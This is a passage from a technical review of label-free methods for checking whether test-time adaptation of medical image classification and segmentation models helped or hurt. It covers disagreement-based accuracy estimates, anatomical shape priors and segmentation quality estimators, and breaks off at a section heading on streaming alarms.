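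The comparison is more promising when the source models already fall on a line. Kim and colleagues examined four distribution shifts of this kind, none of them medical, in which adaptation left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The models still fell on a line after adaptation, so ALine could in principle have detected the drops in accuracy.

ALine also works less well for some architectures and adaptation methods. The linear trends it relies on were less consistent for networks with layer normalization and weak for a method that adapts only the final classifier. Recalibration did not reduce the estimation error on ImageNet-C, where the simpler difference-of-confidences estimate was off by only 2.63 points.

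Kim and colleagues also used the collection of networks to choose Tent's settings. On the tissue slides, they picked the adapted network with the highest accuracy on labelled source images. This came within 0.62 points of the best available choice on average, while picking the network with the lowest entropy lost 32.29 points. But choosing between adapted networks is easier than judging whether to adapt, because the source model lies on a different line or on none.

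### Consistency under image augmentation

Augmentation consistency is the easiest way to get several predictions because it needs no extra networks and no dropout. The hospital flips, rotates or recolours each scan, runs the same model on every version, and counts how often the prediction changes. For segmentation, it can flip the predicted mask back and compute its Dice score against the mask predicted for the original scan.

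The basic weakness of using agreement to estimate accuracy, as with Verma's flip check, is that predictions can agree because they repeat the same mistake. A model that mistakes a bright artefact for a bleed will probably do so again when the image is mirrored. Cygert and colleagues also found consistency of little use for choosing adaptation settings.

The opposite error is also possible, because augmentation can change a correct prediction. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) tested four kinds of model on 28-by-28-pixel medical images of colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Averaging the predictions for 50 augmented versions of each image lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. A ResNet-18's accuracy on colon tissue fell from 87.0% to 55.4%.

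Medeiros did not test consistency as an estimate of error, but the results show that it could be far off. Replacing each colon image with a single augmented version lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by as much as 43 points, so in the worst case at least 43% of its predictions must have changed. A hospital that used the share of changed predictions to estimate the error rate would have gotten at least 43%, when the true error rate on the original images was 13%.

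Medeiros mainly blames batch normalization, because the stored statistics don't fit the augmented images. Models without batch normalization also lost up to 8.8 points, so that can't be the full explanation. At such low resolution, a small rotation alters much of the image, so the loss may be smaller on full-size scans.

Batch normalization creates a problem for comparing the two models. Suppose the hospital brightens a whole batch of scans by the same amount and the adapted model recomputes its statistics on the brightened batch. The normalization removes the change, as it removed the scanner shift in the first invented example of a single channel. The adapted model's predictions stay practically the same, while the source model's may change, so the adapted model looks more consistent even if its diagnoses are no better. The hospital can avoid this by computing the adapted model's statistics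 on the original scans and keeping them fixed when it augments those scans.

### What a hospital with one model can run

Most of these methods need something beyond the delivered model and unlabelled scans.

| Method | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between trained networks | Further networks from the developer |
| Self-training ensembles | Labelled source data and repeated training |
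| ALine | Many networks and labelled source images |
| AETTA | Access to the network's layers |
| Augmentation consistency | Nothing |

A hospital with no source data can therefore use only AETTA and augmentation consistency. AETTA also requires the hospital to choose a dropout rate, which affects the estimate. At a rate of zero, for example, the copies are identical and never disagree. Lee and colleagues used 0.4 for ten classes, 0.3 for a hundred and 0.2 for a thousand. They did not test two-class models, which are common in diagnosis, and a hospital without labels can't check whether its chosen rate gives an accurate estimate.

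One could compare AETTA's accuracy estimates for the source and adapted models, but the method's correction for lopsided predictions distorts the comparison whenever adaptation changes how often the model predicts disease.

Hospitals could check accuracy better if developers delivered several separately trained networks instead of one. Without any source data, a hospital could recalibrate each network and measure how often they disagree. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the accuracy estimate based on this disagreement was off by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C after recalibration. On the tissue slides it was off by 6.5 points after Tent and by 12.0 points for the source models, so there too accuracy was harder to estimate for the model the hospital already had.

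## Does an anatomically plausible segmentation mean a correct one?

Predictions can agree because they share the same mistake, but a segmentation can also be checked against known anatomy. A spleen is normally one solid piece of roughly known size, and the left ventricle of the heart sits inside a ring of muscle. A mask that breaks such rules is probably wrong even if every version of the model produces it. But a mask can follow all of them and still be wrong, because these checks use only the mask, not the scan. A mask that fits one patient well and another badly gets the same plausibility score for both.

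### Size, pieces and forbidden contacts

The simplest check counts the marked voxels (the pixels of a 3D scan) and compares the total with an expected range. *HD-TTA* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026), for example, flags any brain tumour mask smaller than 300 voxels. A size check catches masks that are empty, tiny or have leaked across much of the image.

A mask that is too small has a limited Dice score. If the organ fills at least m voxels and the mask marks only a, with a below m, then

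Dice ≤ 2a / (a + m)

because the overlap cannot exceed a and the reference mask cannot be smaller than m. If a spleen must measure at least 100 millilitres and the mask marks 10, Dice is at most 0.18. An empty mask of an organ that is certainly in the scan scores zero, so the other model's mask cannot be worse. A size within the range guarantees nothing, since a mask of exactly the right size can miss the organ completely.

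Fixed ranges are hard to set when a scan shows only part of the body. *MedSAM2-Anatomy* (2026), a system for segmenting muscles and bones, uses a relative rule instead. It skips a structure if its first rough mask is less than 15% as large as the mask of its counterpart on the other side of the body. This removes slivers at the edge of a scan, but the rule can't be applied if the user requested only one side or the counterpart's mask is empty. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) review other methods in *Multi Task Consistency Guided Source-Free Test-Time Domain Adaptation Medical Image Segmentation*. These methods predict how much of each image a structure should fill, or compare the position of its centre with an average.

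Rules about pieces, holes and contacts require knowledge of the anatomy. *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues, 2020) lists 16 for cross-sectional heart MRI. The left ventricle, right ventricle and heart muscle must each be a single piece without holes, with no gaps between them. The right ventricle must touch the muscle, while the left must touch neither the right ventricle nor the background. The remaining rules forbid sharp dents and irregular outlines. These rules catch fragmented masks and leaks through the heart wall. A violation shows that the mask contains an error, but the error may be as small as a one-pixel hole.

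### Distance from typical anatomy

An atlas is an average mask built from many patients. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pay Attention to the Atlas*, build theirs from the source hospital's reference masks. A second network then shifts, stretches and bends a predicted mask to fit the atlas, and the difference that remains is the score. It can reveal missing parts and stray pieces, but the alignment removes much of any error in position or size, so a well-shaped mask in the wrong place could still match the atlas closely.

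Another approach is to test whether a network that has learned normal shapes can reproduce the mask. *CADS* (2025) describes a network that learns to draw reference masks from short numerical codes. For a new mask, the method finds the code that best reproduces it, then measures the Hausdorff distance between the mask and its reproduction, which is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A malformed mask is hard to reproduce, so the distance is large. *SHAPE* (2026) scores the shape of each structure and the directions between structures' centres, so it can detect organs in an impossible arrangement.

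| Check | What the hospital needs beforehand | Failures it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Expected range | Empty, tiny or vastly overgrown masks |
| Pieces, holes, contacts | Anatomical rules | Fragments, gaps, leaks into neighbouring structures |
| Atlas | Atlas and alignment network built from source masks | Missing parts, stray pieces |
| Denoising autoencoder | Network trained on source masks | Misplaced chunks, broken shapes |
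| Shape energy | Network trained on source images and masks | Local errors in the outline |

For the last three, the developer would have to deliver the extra networks with the model, since the hospital has no source data.

### The denoising autoencoder

Karani and colleagues train their autoencoder on reference masks that they have deliberately spoiled. They copy up to 200 cubes, each up to 20 voxels wide, from random places in a mask to other random places, and train the network to restore the original. At the new hospital, they pass each predicted mask z through the trained network D. The plausibility score is

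Dice(z, D(z))

A score near 1 means the autoencoder changed the mask very little, and a low score means it changed the mask a lot.

Their method also uses the plausibility score to adapt the model. A small network of three convolutional layers adjusts the scan's contrast before the main network segments it. For each scan, the method changes only this small network to raise the score, and keeps the version with the highest score.

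Karani and colleagues plotted the score against true Dice for individual patients during adaptation, on one brain and one prostate dataset. They describe the two as correlated but give no coefficient. The plots support using the score to guide the small network, but they don't show how often a higher-scoring mask has a lower Dice.

When the same score was used to adapt the whole model, more plausible segmentations were not necessarily more accurate. The table compares this approach with the unadapted model and with adapting only the contrast network. The Hausdorff distance is the 95th percentile, which ignores the most extreme points, and lower is better.

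| Images | Dice, unadapted | Dice, contrast network adapted | Dice, whole model adapted | Hausdorff, unadapted | Hausdorff, whole model adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, another site | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.671 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Brain MRI, T1 to T2 | 0.083 | 0.733 | 0.650 | 55.8 | 13.7 |
| Prostate MRI, Zurich | 0.769 | 0.790 | 0.718 | 55.8 | 15.5 |
| Prostate MRI, PROMISE12 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.606 | 26.9 | 16.1 |
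| Heart MRI | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.713 | 13.9 | 4.8 |

Adapting the whole model improved the Hausdorff distance on all five datasets but lowered Dice on four. The exception was the T2 brain images, where the unadapted model had practically failed. According to Karani and colleagues, the masks became more plausible and lost stray pieces but became less accurate around the edges.

Replacing the predicted mask with the autoencoder's corrected version lowered Dice on brain MRI from another site, from 0.753 to 0.706 after one pass, 0.633 after ten and 0.529 after a hundred. On the two prostate datasets, one pass raised Dice by 0.020 and 0.037. The brain masks contain many more structures than the prostate masks, and the autoencoder corrects them without seeing the scan, so it can replace a patient's real anatomy with a more typical version.

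### Shape energy, patch by patch

A single score for a whole mask doesn't show where the error is. In *Progressive Test Time Energy Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) divide the mask into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and give each one an energy, a number that is lower for more plausible patches.

Training the energy network requires examples of bad masks. To produce them, the method adds faint noise, chosen to increase the segmentation network's error, to source images. It then compares the resulting masks with the reference masks patch by patch, and counts a patch as wrong if it differs by more than a set threshold. Artificial distortions and holes provide further examples. At the new hospital, the method takes ten small steps that adjust the segmentation network's batch-normalization layers to lower the energy. It restores the original weights after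 each batch.

The method worked well on heart MRI. Zhang and colleagues tested three network designs on six transfers and scored the left ventricle and the heart muscle separately. The adapted model had a higher Dice score than the unadapted model in all 36 comparisons. The largest gain for the left ventricle was from 0.408 to 0.600.

This record provides little evidence about whether the energy could detect harm, because none of the 36 adaptations lowered Dice. Tent raised Dice in 32 of the same 36 comparisons, so even a rule that always accepted Tent's changes would have looked good here.

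Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the energy network could tell wrong patches from correct ones. Its accuracy was between 92% and 97% on three of the transfers. However, a 256-by-256 image has 256 patches, most of them probably correct background, so a detector that called every patch correct could also score highly. An entirely empty mask could have low energy everywhere, because it consists of background patches like those found in any correct mask. A hospital would therefore also need to check the size of the segmented region.

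The paper doesn't report whether energy correlates with Dice. The closest evidence comes from one transfer, where Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps used to lower the energy. The table gives the U-Net's results for the heart muscle. Surface distance is the average gap between the predicted and reference outlines.

| Steps | Dice | Surface distance, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 13.8 |
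| 3 | 0.578 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.587 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 0.594 | 11.7 |

Dice kept rising after the third step, but the outline moved further from the reference. Zhang and colleagues suspect the method had begun to create shapes in the wrong parts of the image, because the energy depends only on the mask.

### Valid hearts and compact tumours

Painchaud and colleagues applied their 16 rules to the output of 11 heart segmentation methods on the same 1,076 MRI slices. The method with the highest Dice, 0.926, had 128 invalid slices. Another had only 89 but a Dice of 0.835, and a third had 324 and a Dice of 0.907. In 40 of the 53 pairs of methods that differ on both measures, the method with fewer invalid slices had the higher Dice. The number of invalid slices is informative, but choosing by it would have picked the method with the lower Dice about a quarter of the time. These were different methods,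 none adapted to the data, so the error rate could be quite different for a source model and its adapted version.

They then corrected the invalid masks. Their full correction changes a mask just enough to satisfy the rules. It left none of the 11 methods with an invalid slice, but it lowered Dice for all of them, by 0.002 to 0.005 for ten and by 0.048 for the other. A cruder version removed every invalid slice by replacing each invalid mask with the most similar valid heart from the training data, but Dice fell from 0.907 to 0.752 for one method and from 0.800 to 0.455 for another. A hospital that judged only by the rules would have preferred these much less accurate masks to the originals.

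HD-TTA is a similar example with tumours. Jhawar and Wang trained a network on adult gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and applied it to 99 children with brain tumours and 144 patients with meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. Their method refines a mask if it is very small or if more than 5% of it is uncertain. It makes a compact version by smoothing the mask and pulling outlying parts towards the centre, and an expanded version that extends to visible edges in the scan. It uses the expanded version only if the added tissue is about as bright as the tumour's core. The method adjusts the output scores directly and does not change the normalization statistics.

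In the table, precision is the share of marked voxels that really are tumour, and boundary distance is the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance.

| Tumours and policy | Dice | Precision | Boundary distance, mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, unadapted | 0.865 | 0.829 | 8.2 |
| Children, flagged masks refined | 0.873 | 0.863 | 5.4 |
| Children, all masks refined | 0.854 | 0.902 | 6.2 |
| Meningioma, unadapted | 0.128 | 0.138 | 73.5 |
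| Meningioma, flagged masks refined | 0.106 | 0.196 | 64.6 |

Refining every child's mask gave the highest precision but a lower Dice than leaving the masks alone. Jhawar and Wang explain that compaction had deleted real tumour along with the false positives. For meningiomas, precision and boundary distance improved while Dice fell by 0.022. That fall is weak evidence on its own, because Dice was too low for either version to be usable and scores varied greatly between patients.

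### The wrong place, and the wrong idea of normal

A mask can satisfy every shape rule and still be in the wrong place. Suppose an organ covers 1,000 pixels. The source model marks all of them plus three stray specks totalling 30 pixels, so its mask breaks the rule that the organ must be one connected piece, but its Dice score is 0.985. The adapted model marks one smooth region of 1,000 pixels, 400 of them outside the organ. Its mask satisfies the shape rules, but its Dice score is 0.6. Choosing between the two by plausibility would select the less accurate mask.

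Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of failure after training a model on ultrasound views that show two heart chambers and moving it to views that show four. Lowering the energy removed stray pieces when the model had initially marked the correct chamber, but did not correct the mistake when it had marked the wrong one. Painchaud and colleagues likewise warn that if a mask barely overlaps the heart, their method moves it to the nearest valid shape, which may be no closer to the heart's true shape. In one ultrasound image, the corrected mask lay at right angles to the true heart.

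Disease can also make a correct mask look implausible. One of Painchaud and colleagues' rules for ultrasound rejects a mask if the left ventricle is too wide for the thickness of its wall. In dilated cardiomyopathy, the ventricle is enlarged and its wall is often thin, so they set their thresholds on data that included sick patients to avoid rejecting such hearts. If they had used only healthy hearts, the rule could have rejected an adapted model's correct mask of a dilated ventricle and accepted a source model's mask that was too small. Karani and colleagues similarly assume that the new hospital's patients have structures like those in the source data, whether healthy or abnormal. It is not known how often a prior learned from healthy anatomy rejects correct masks of diseased organs, but the rate probably depends on the disease.

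Many lesions have no typical shape to learn. A brain may contain one large tumour or a dozen small ones, so neither the number of pieces nor the total size is a reliable sign that a mask is correct. A rule that favours compact masks will tend to delete small separate lesions. Jhawar and Wang mention that the tumours in their meningioma data were often small or fragmented, which may partly explain why Dice fell.

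### When the same prior drove the adaptation

A high plausibility score is weak evidence of improvement if the adaptation method was designed to raise it. Karani and colleagues' method searches for the contrast adjustment that gives the best score, so the final mask's score mainly shows that the search succeeded, much as low entropy after Tent mainly shows that Tent's entropy minimization succeeded. The same is true of the energy in Zhang and colleagues' method. *SHAPE* uses its plausibility score to set how much the model's own masks count as training labels, so a good score after that training is also partly a result of the method's design.

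Such methods can still work well. Guo and colleagues compared four priors for guiding adaptation on prostate MRI from six hospitals. The unadapted U-Net had a mean Dice of 0.661, and Tent raised it to 0.673. Adding an expected size to Tent's objective gave 0.739, and adding shape statistics gave 0.751. Karani and colleagues' autoencoder reached 0.720 and the atlas 0.787. All four raised Dice at every hospital. The prostate's fairly regular shape favours these methods, however. The comparison also didn't test whether any of the priors could pick the better of two finished masks.

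Recalibration doesn't optimize a shape score, so a more plausible mask afterwards is less circular evidence than it would be after adapting with a shape prior. A hospital that does adapt its model with a shape prior could judge the result with a different check. For example, it could adapt with an autoencoder and then test the masks against anatomical rules. That check would be only partly independent of the adaptation, because the autoencoder learned from reference masks that already obey most of those rules.

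## Can a segmentation quality estimator judge the adapted masks?

Unlike the anatomical checks, a segmentation quality estimator uses the scan as well as the predicted mask. It estimates the Dice score the mask would get against an expert's outline. A hospital could run the source and adapted models on the same scans, estimate Dice for both sets of masks, and keep the model with the higher average. Published estimators can often find bad masks, but choosing between two models is harder.

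### Treating the predicted mask as the truth

Reverse classification accuracy (RCA), which dates from 2017, needs some reference images with expert masks. For each new scan it works as follows:

1. Treat the predicted mask as correct and build a segmenter from that one scan and its mask.
2. Run the segmenter on the reference images.
3. Compute the Dice score of each result against the expert mask.
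4. Take the best of these scores as the estimate for the new scan.

If the predicted mask is good, the segmenter should do well on at least one reference image. If the mask outlines the wrong tissue, the segmenter will probably do the same in the reference images and score low on all of them. The estimate is the highest score, so scores of 0.61, 0.74 and 0.82 on three reference images would give an estimate of 0.82.

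The best of the older versions align the new scan with each reference image and transfer the mask, which takes about a minute per scan. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an in-context segmenter, a network that segments new images from an example without further training. The paper tests two of these networks. UniverSeg, which was trained on 53 medical datasets, takes 0.37 seconds. SAM 2 is a video model that processes the new scan and the reference image as two frames of a video, which takes 0.70 seconds. For each scan, the method selects the most similar reference images, and eight were enough for good estimates.

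Cosarinsky and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, including CT, X-ray, ultrasound and microscope images. They saved a U-Net at different stages of training to get masks of widely varying quality. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true Dice for three structures. The last two columns use the entropy of repeated predictions, obtained by augmenting the image or applying dropout.

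| Structure | RCA with UniverSeg | RCA with SAM 2 | Augmentation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, CT | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Lungs, X-ray | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Heart, X-ray | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

On cell nuclei, which have irregular shapes, the SAM 2 version still reached a correlation of about 0.76, while the alignment method failed completely.

### How wide the intervals are

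Cosarinsky and colleagues also put an interval around each estimate, using split conformal prediction, which turns errors on labelled calibration images into a margin. They compute Dice on 32 reference images and take the 30th and 90th percentiles, q_low and q_high, as a provisional interval. For each calibration image, whose true Dice y they know, they then measure how far y lies outside the interval:

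s = max(q_low − y, y − q_high)

The margin m is the value that about 90% of the calibration images do not exceed. The final interval runs from q_low − m to q_high + m. For example, if the percentiles q_low and q_high are 0.70 and 0.80 and m is 0.04, the interval runs from 0.66 to 0.84.

These intervals should contain the true Dice for 90% of images. With SAM 2, the actual share ranged from 82% to 95% and fell below the target on four of the ten datasets. In a further experiment on liver CT, the average interval width was between 0.12 and 0.19. Only 54% of the intervals contained the true Dice with 200 calibration images, and 78% with 1,000.

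The method should reach about 90% at either size if the calibration and test images are interchangeable, so the shortfall suggests they weren't. The liver images are slices from only 20 CT scans, which may be part of the reason. Cosarinsky and colleagues likewise blame differences between calibration and test images for the shortfalls in their main experiment.

A hospital would have to label a few hundred of its own scans to calibrate the intervals for them, and those labels would be enough to compare the two models without the estimator.

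### One estimate for a whole set of scans

The choice between two models depends on their average Dice, which Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate directly in *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data*. They give UniverSeg up to 64 scans with the model's predicted masks as examples, run it on labelled training images, and compute its average Dice on them. They then use a straight line fitted on labelled test images to convert this figure into an estimate of the model's true average Dice.

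For each of six datasets, they trained a U-Net and saved it at 20 points during training. They then estimated the Dice of all 20 versions on further images from the same dataset.

| Images | Average error in Dice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, pubic bone joint and fetal head | 0.007 | 0.991 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.013 | 0.997 |
| Skin lesions | 0.013 | 0.969 |
| Heart MRI | 0.025 | 0.999 |
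| Ultrasound, fetal head | 0.031 | 0.998 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.059 | 0.882 |

This is the nearest published evidence on comparing models. For heart MRI and the second ultrasound dataset, the correlation is almost perfect despite errors of 0.025 and 0.031. These estimates must be off in a consistent way, such as being too high for every version, and such errors would largely cancel when comparing versions.

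However, the correlations are less impressive than they look, because the 20 versions run from barely trained to fully trained, and one very poor early version can produce a high correlation by itself. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the method could rank two good versions correctly. Zou and colleagues also took all the images for each test from a single dataset, so they did not test a move to another hospital.

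*MID* (2026) describes another score for a whole set. It measures how much the pairs of scans and masks differ from correctly labelled reference pairs. On prostate MRI with simulated artefacts, the score worsened steadily as Dice fell. But the artefacts altered the scans as well as the masks, so the experiment does not show how well the score would distinguish between two sets of masks for the same scans.

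### Learning from flawed masks

A learned estimator needs training on many flawed masks whose true Dice is known. For *QCResUNet*, Qiu, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) made these masks from brain tumour MRI. Some came from two kinds of segmentation network, trained on different combinations of MRI sequences and saved at various stages of training. They made others by rotating, shifting and stretching expert masks. This gave 98,048 training masks, from which they sampled evenly across all levels of Dice. Their estimator takes the MRI sequences and a mask, and predicts the mask's Dice score and a map of likely errors.

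The table gives the average error in Dice, with the correlation in brackets. The uncertainty method predicts Dice from features of a dropout uncertainty map.

| Test images | QCResUNet | Uncertainty method | RCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, same collection | 0.064 (0.968) | 0.144 (0.784) | 0.315 (0.624) |
| Brain tumours, sub-Saharan Africa | 0.060 (0.964) | 0.165 (0.703) | 0.302 (0.604) |
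| Brain tumours, Washington University | 0.087 (0.912) | 0.187 (0.617) | 0.308 (0.504) |
| Heart MRI, trained separately | 0.057 (0.955) | 0.085 (0.859) | 0.291 (0.808) |

RCA did badly on tumours because they vary so much that there may be no reference image that resembles the new one. On the heart, it ranked the masks in roughly the right order, but its Dice estimates were off by 0.291 on average. QCResUNet's error stayed small, at 0.062, on masks from a third kind of segmentation network that had produced none of its training masks. That is encouraging because an adapted model is also a new source of masks.

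Qiu and colleagues tested on masks spread evenly from very poor to excellent, which raises the correlation. Their figures for the first row imply that the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.08. If true Dice is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independent errors of that size give a correlation of 0.96. At a hospital where most masks are similar in quality and Dice has a standard deviation of 0.05, errors of the same size give a correlation of 0.53.

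QCResUNet is also worse at locating errors in good masks, because the remaining errors are thin strips along the boundary. Qiu and colleagues consider this unimportant, since good masks need little correction, but two good models may differ only in those strips. Larger errors can also be hard to find. *SegQC* (2024) describes a similar network for fetal MRI that detected errors over 100 square millimetres on brain slices with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.74, so nearly half its detections were false alarms and it missed about a quarter of the errors.

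Sikha, Riera-Marín and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling*, add a map of the segmentation model's uncertainty to the quality estimator's inputs. They report a correlation of 0.966 on skin lesions and 0.650 on the liver. They also report an R² of 0.850 for the liver. Under the usual definitions, the two liver figures cannot describe the same predictions, because R² cannot exceed the squared correlation of 0.42. Uncertainty is also a risky input for judging a model adapted with Tent, because Tent lowers entropy, which could raise the estimated Dice even if the masks do not improve.

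### Six datasets, several ways to find failures

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared a learned estimator with simpler methods on six datasets, five of which had a shift between training and test images.

| Dataset | Test cases | Of which shifted | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI, single slices | 1,565 | 1,252 | Artificial artefacts |
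| Brain tumour MRI | 100 | 50 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart MRI | 450 | 390 | Other scanner manufacturers |
| Prostate MRI | 92 | 86 | Other institutions |
| Covid-19 lesions, CT | 109 | 70 | Other institutions |
| Kidney tumour CT | 122 | 0 | None |

The main comparison included five kinds of score:

- The average entropy of a single network's predictions.
- Pairwise Dice, the average overlap between the masks of several networks, or of several dropout copies of one network.
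- Quality regression, a network that predicts Dice from the scan and mask.
- The distance of the segmentation network's internal features from those of the training scans (the Mahalanobis distance).
- How well a network trained on correct masks can reproduce the predicted mask.

They did not test RCA.

The benchmark's metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The risk r of a case is 1 minus its Dice score. The method sorts the n cases from most to least trusted, finds the average risk among the k most trusted for every k, and averages the results:

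AURC = (1/n) · Σ_k (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

Sorting three cases with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 from lowest to highest risk gives running averages of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. The AURC is the mean of these averages, 0.18. The reverse order gives an AURC of 0.43. A lower AURC means that the more trusted cases have lower risk on average.

Pairwise Dice among five networks did best overall, and the dropout version was a close second. Quality regression often came third but did poorly on the prostate and Covid datasets. It had only 26 prostate cases to learn from, and both datasets had strong shifts. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, Zenk and colleagues did not balance the regression model's training masks across levels of Dice, so a better-trained estimator might have scored higher.

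The average entropy of one network was clearly better than a random order only on the heart and prostate datasets. On the kidney and Covid datasets, its AURC was more than 0.1 worse than that of pairwise Dice. The internal-feature distance was the best method for recognizing shifted scans on most datasets, but it was not among the best at finding failures. This difference matters at a new hospital, where every scan may be unfamiliar but only some of the masks are bad.

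Part of the ensemble's advantage came from better segmentation, because AURC rewards accurate masks as well as correct ordering. Its ordering was also better on every dataset except the kidney dataset, where some of its failures went undetected because all five networks marked the same nonexistent extra kidney. On a Covid scan, pairwise Dice was far from the true Dice. Such an error is harmless if the order is still right, but it would matter when comparing two models' average scores.

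Screening can also discard many masks. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), screening by entropy discarded 35% of the masks, and screening by variance or mutual information discarded about 26%.

### Sorting hospitals, patients and models

A later comparison suggests that benchmarks can overstate how well a method works within one hospital. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, scored masks from 86 prostate cases at five sites and 320 hippocampus cases in two collections. The prostate model's mean Dice ranged from 0.18 at one site to 0.89 at another. When all the cases are evaluated together, a method can score well by separating difficult sites from easy ones, even if it can't separate good masks from bad ones within a site.

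Joham and colleagues therefore also scored each site separately. The table gives the AURC minus that of a perfect ordering, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The shape score measures how unusual the mask's geometry is, and the image-and-mask score uses features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network.

| Method | Prostate, within sites | Hippocampus, within sites |
|---|---|---|
| RCA by alignment | 2.2 | 1.9 |
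| Pairwise Dice, five networks | 3.7 | about 1.5 |
| Shape score | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Image-and-mask score | 3.0 | 2.2 |

RCA had the best average, but its lead over the two new scores was too small to rule out chance. A score based on whole-image texture and brightness did much worse on the prostate within sites (7.5) than with all sites pooled (5.5), so its pooled result partly reflected differences between sites.

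Both models segment the same scans, so comparing them removes the differences between patients and between sites. A score computed only from the scan is identical for both models and can't show which is better. Even a score that uses the mask may rank patients mainly by how difficult their scans are. It could put the patients in nearly the right order for each model and still be wrong about which model is better.

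### An average error of 0.05 and a true change of 0.02

Suppose an estimator has an average error of 0.05 Dice, close to the best figures for QCResUNet. The adapted model is truly 0.02 better on every scan. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is 0.063. The estimated change on one scan is the difference between two estimates, so with independent errors its standard deviation is

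√2 · 0.063 = 0.089

On a single scan, the estimator picks the better model 59% of the time. Averaging over 50 scans reduces the standard deviation to 0.089/√50, or about 0.0125, and the estimator then picks the better model 94% of the time. The margin of error at 95% confidence is still about 0.025, which is larger than the change. The hospital would need about 154 scans to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the models differ.

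Real changes vary between patients, which makes the comparison less reliable. If the average gain is 0.02 but individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.10, a sample of 50 patients leads to the wrong choice for the hospital as a whole about 14% of the time. Shared errors make the comparison more reliable, because a noisy scan might lower both estimates by the same amount, which cancels in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors and the same gain on every scan, the estimator would be wrong well under 1% of the time. How well an estimator compares models therefore depends on its error on the difference between the two masks, not its average error for single masks.

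Now suppose that the estimator favours smooth masks. It scores them 0.015 too high on average and rough ones 0.015 too low. The adapted model produces smoother masks but is truly 0.02 worse, perhaps because it cuts off small projections of the organ. The expected estimate of the change is

−0.02 + 0.015 + 0.015 = +0.01

so the estimator will tend to choose the worse model. The table compares the two situations, again with independent random errors.

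| Scans | Wrong choice, no bias, adapted model better | Wrong choice, smoothness bias, adapted model worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 50 | 6% | 79% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 99% |

Averaging removes random error but leaves the bias, so more scans make the wrong choice more certain. The bias would also be hard to notice in a validation study, because it raises the average error for single masks only from 0.050 to 0.051.

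Whether published estimators have such a bias is unknown, but training could easily create one. If the flawed training masks come mainly from half-trained networks, many may have ragged outlines and stray specks, and the estimator could learn to treat roughness as a sign of low Dice. Adaptation can make masks both smoother and less accurate, as Karani and colleagues found when they adapted a whole model with a shape prior.

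Larger changes are easier to detect. In six of Gu and colleagues' ten segmentation transfers, recalibration raised or lowered Dice by more than 0.13. If the errors stayed as small as in this example, 50 scans would be more than enough to detect such a change, and a smoothness bias of 0.03 would be too small to hide it.

### When the estimator moves to the new scanner too

The estimator also has to work on the new hospital's scans. QCResUNet does fairly well across institutions, with an average error of 0.060 on the African scans and 0.087 on the Washington University scans. However, Qiu and colleagues trained it on patients from 23 sites and prepared all the scans in the same way before testing. An estimator trained on one hospital's data would probably do worse, as quality regression did in two of Zenk and colleagues' datasets.

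RCA has a similar difficulty. If the reference images come from the source hospital, the in-context segmenter must use a mask from a new kind of scan to segment an old one. Even a perfect mask might then produce poor results on every reference image. The estimates for both models would be too low. These errors could cancel when the models are compared, but the gap between the estimates could also shrink. If a true change of 0.02 moved the estimate by only 0.006, the unbiased estimator in the example would choose correctly 68% of the time with 50 scans, down from 94%.

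A hospital might avoid this by using public labelled images from a similar scanner as the reference set. Cosarinsky and colleagues needed only eight reference images per scan, though they selected these from a larger collection. This approach is more practical for organs than for tumours, where a suitable reference image may not exist.

Recalibrating the estimator would not be a general remedy. QCResUNet uses instance normalization, so it has no stored statistics to replace. An estimator with batch normalization could be recalibrated, but the hospital would then have to check, again without labels, whether that had helped.

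No published study appears to have used a segmentation quality estimator to accept or reject a recalibrated model. The closest work, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a shape energy to guide the adaptation but not to decide whether to keep the result. It is therefore unknown how often such a check would accept a model that recalibration had made worse, or reject one that it had improved.

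## Can an alarm on a stream of unlabelled cases catch degradation?

The checks so far mostly judge a finished model on a fixed set of scans, but a model running Tent changes with every batch. A check in January does not cover the version in use in March, when the scanner or patients may also be different. A statistical alarm monitors cases as they arrive and goes off once there is enough evidence that performance has fallen too far. The most developed alarm for adapting models detected several serious failures without labels from the new site. However, it compares the adapted model with the source model's performance at the source hospital, so it can't show which model is better at the new hospital.

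### Why repeated checks need a different test

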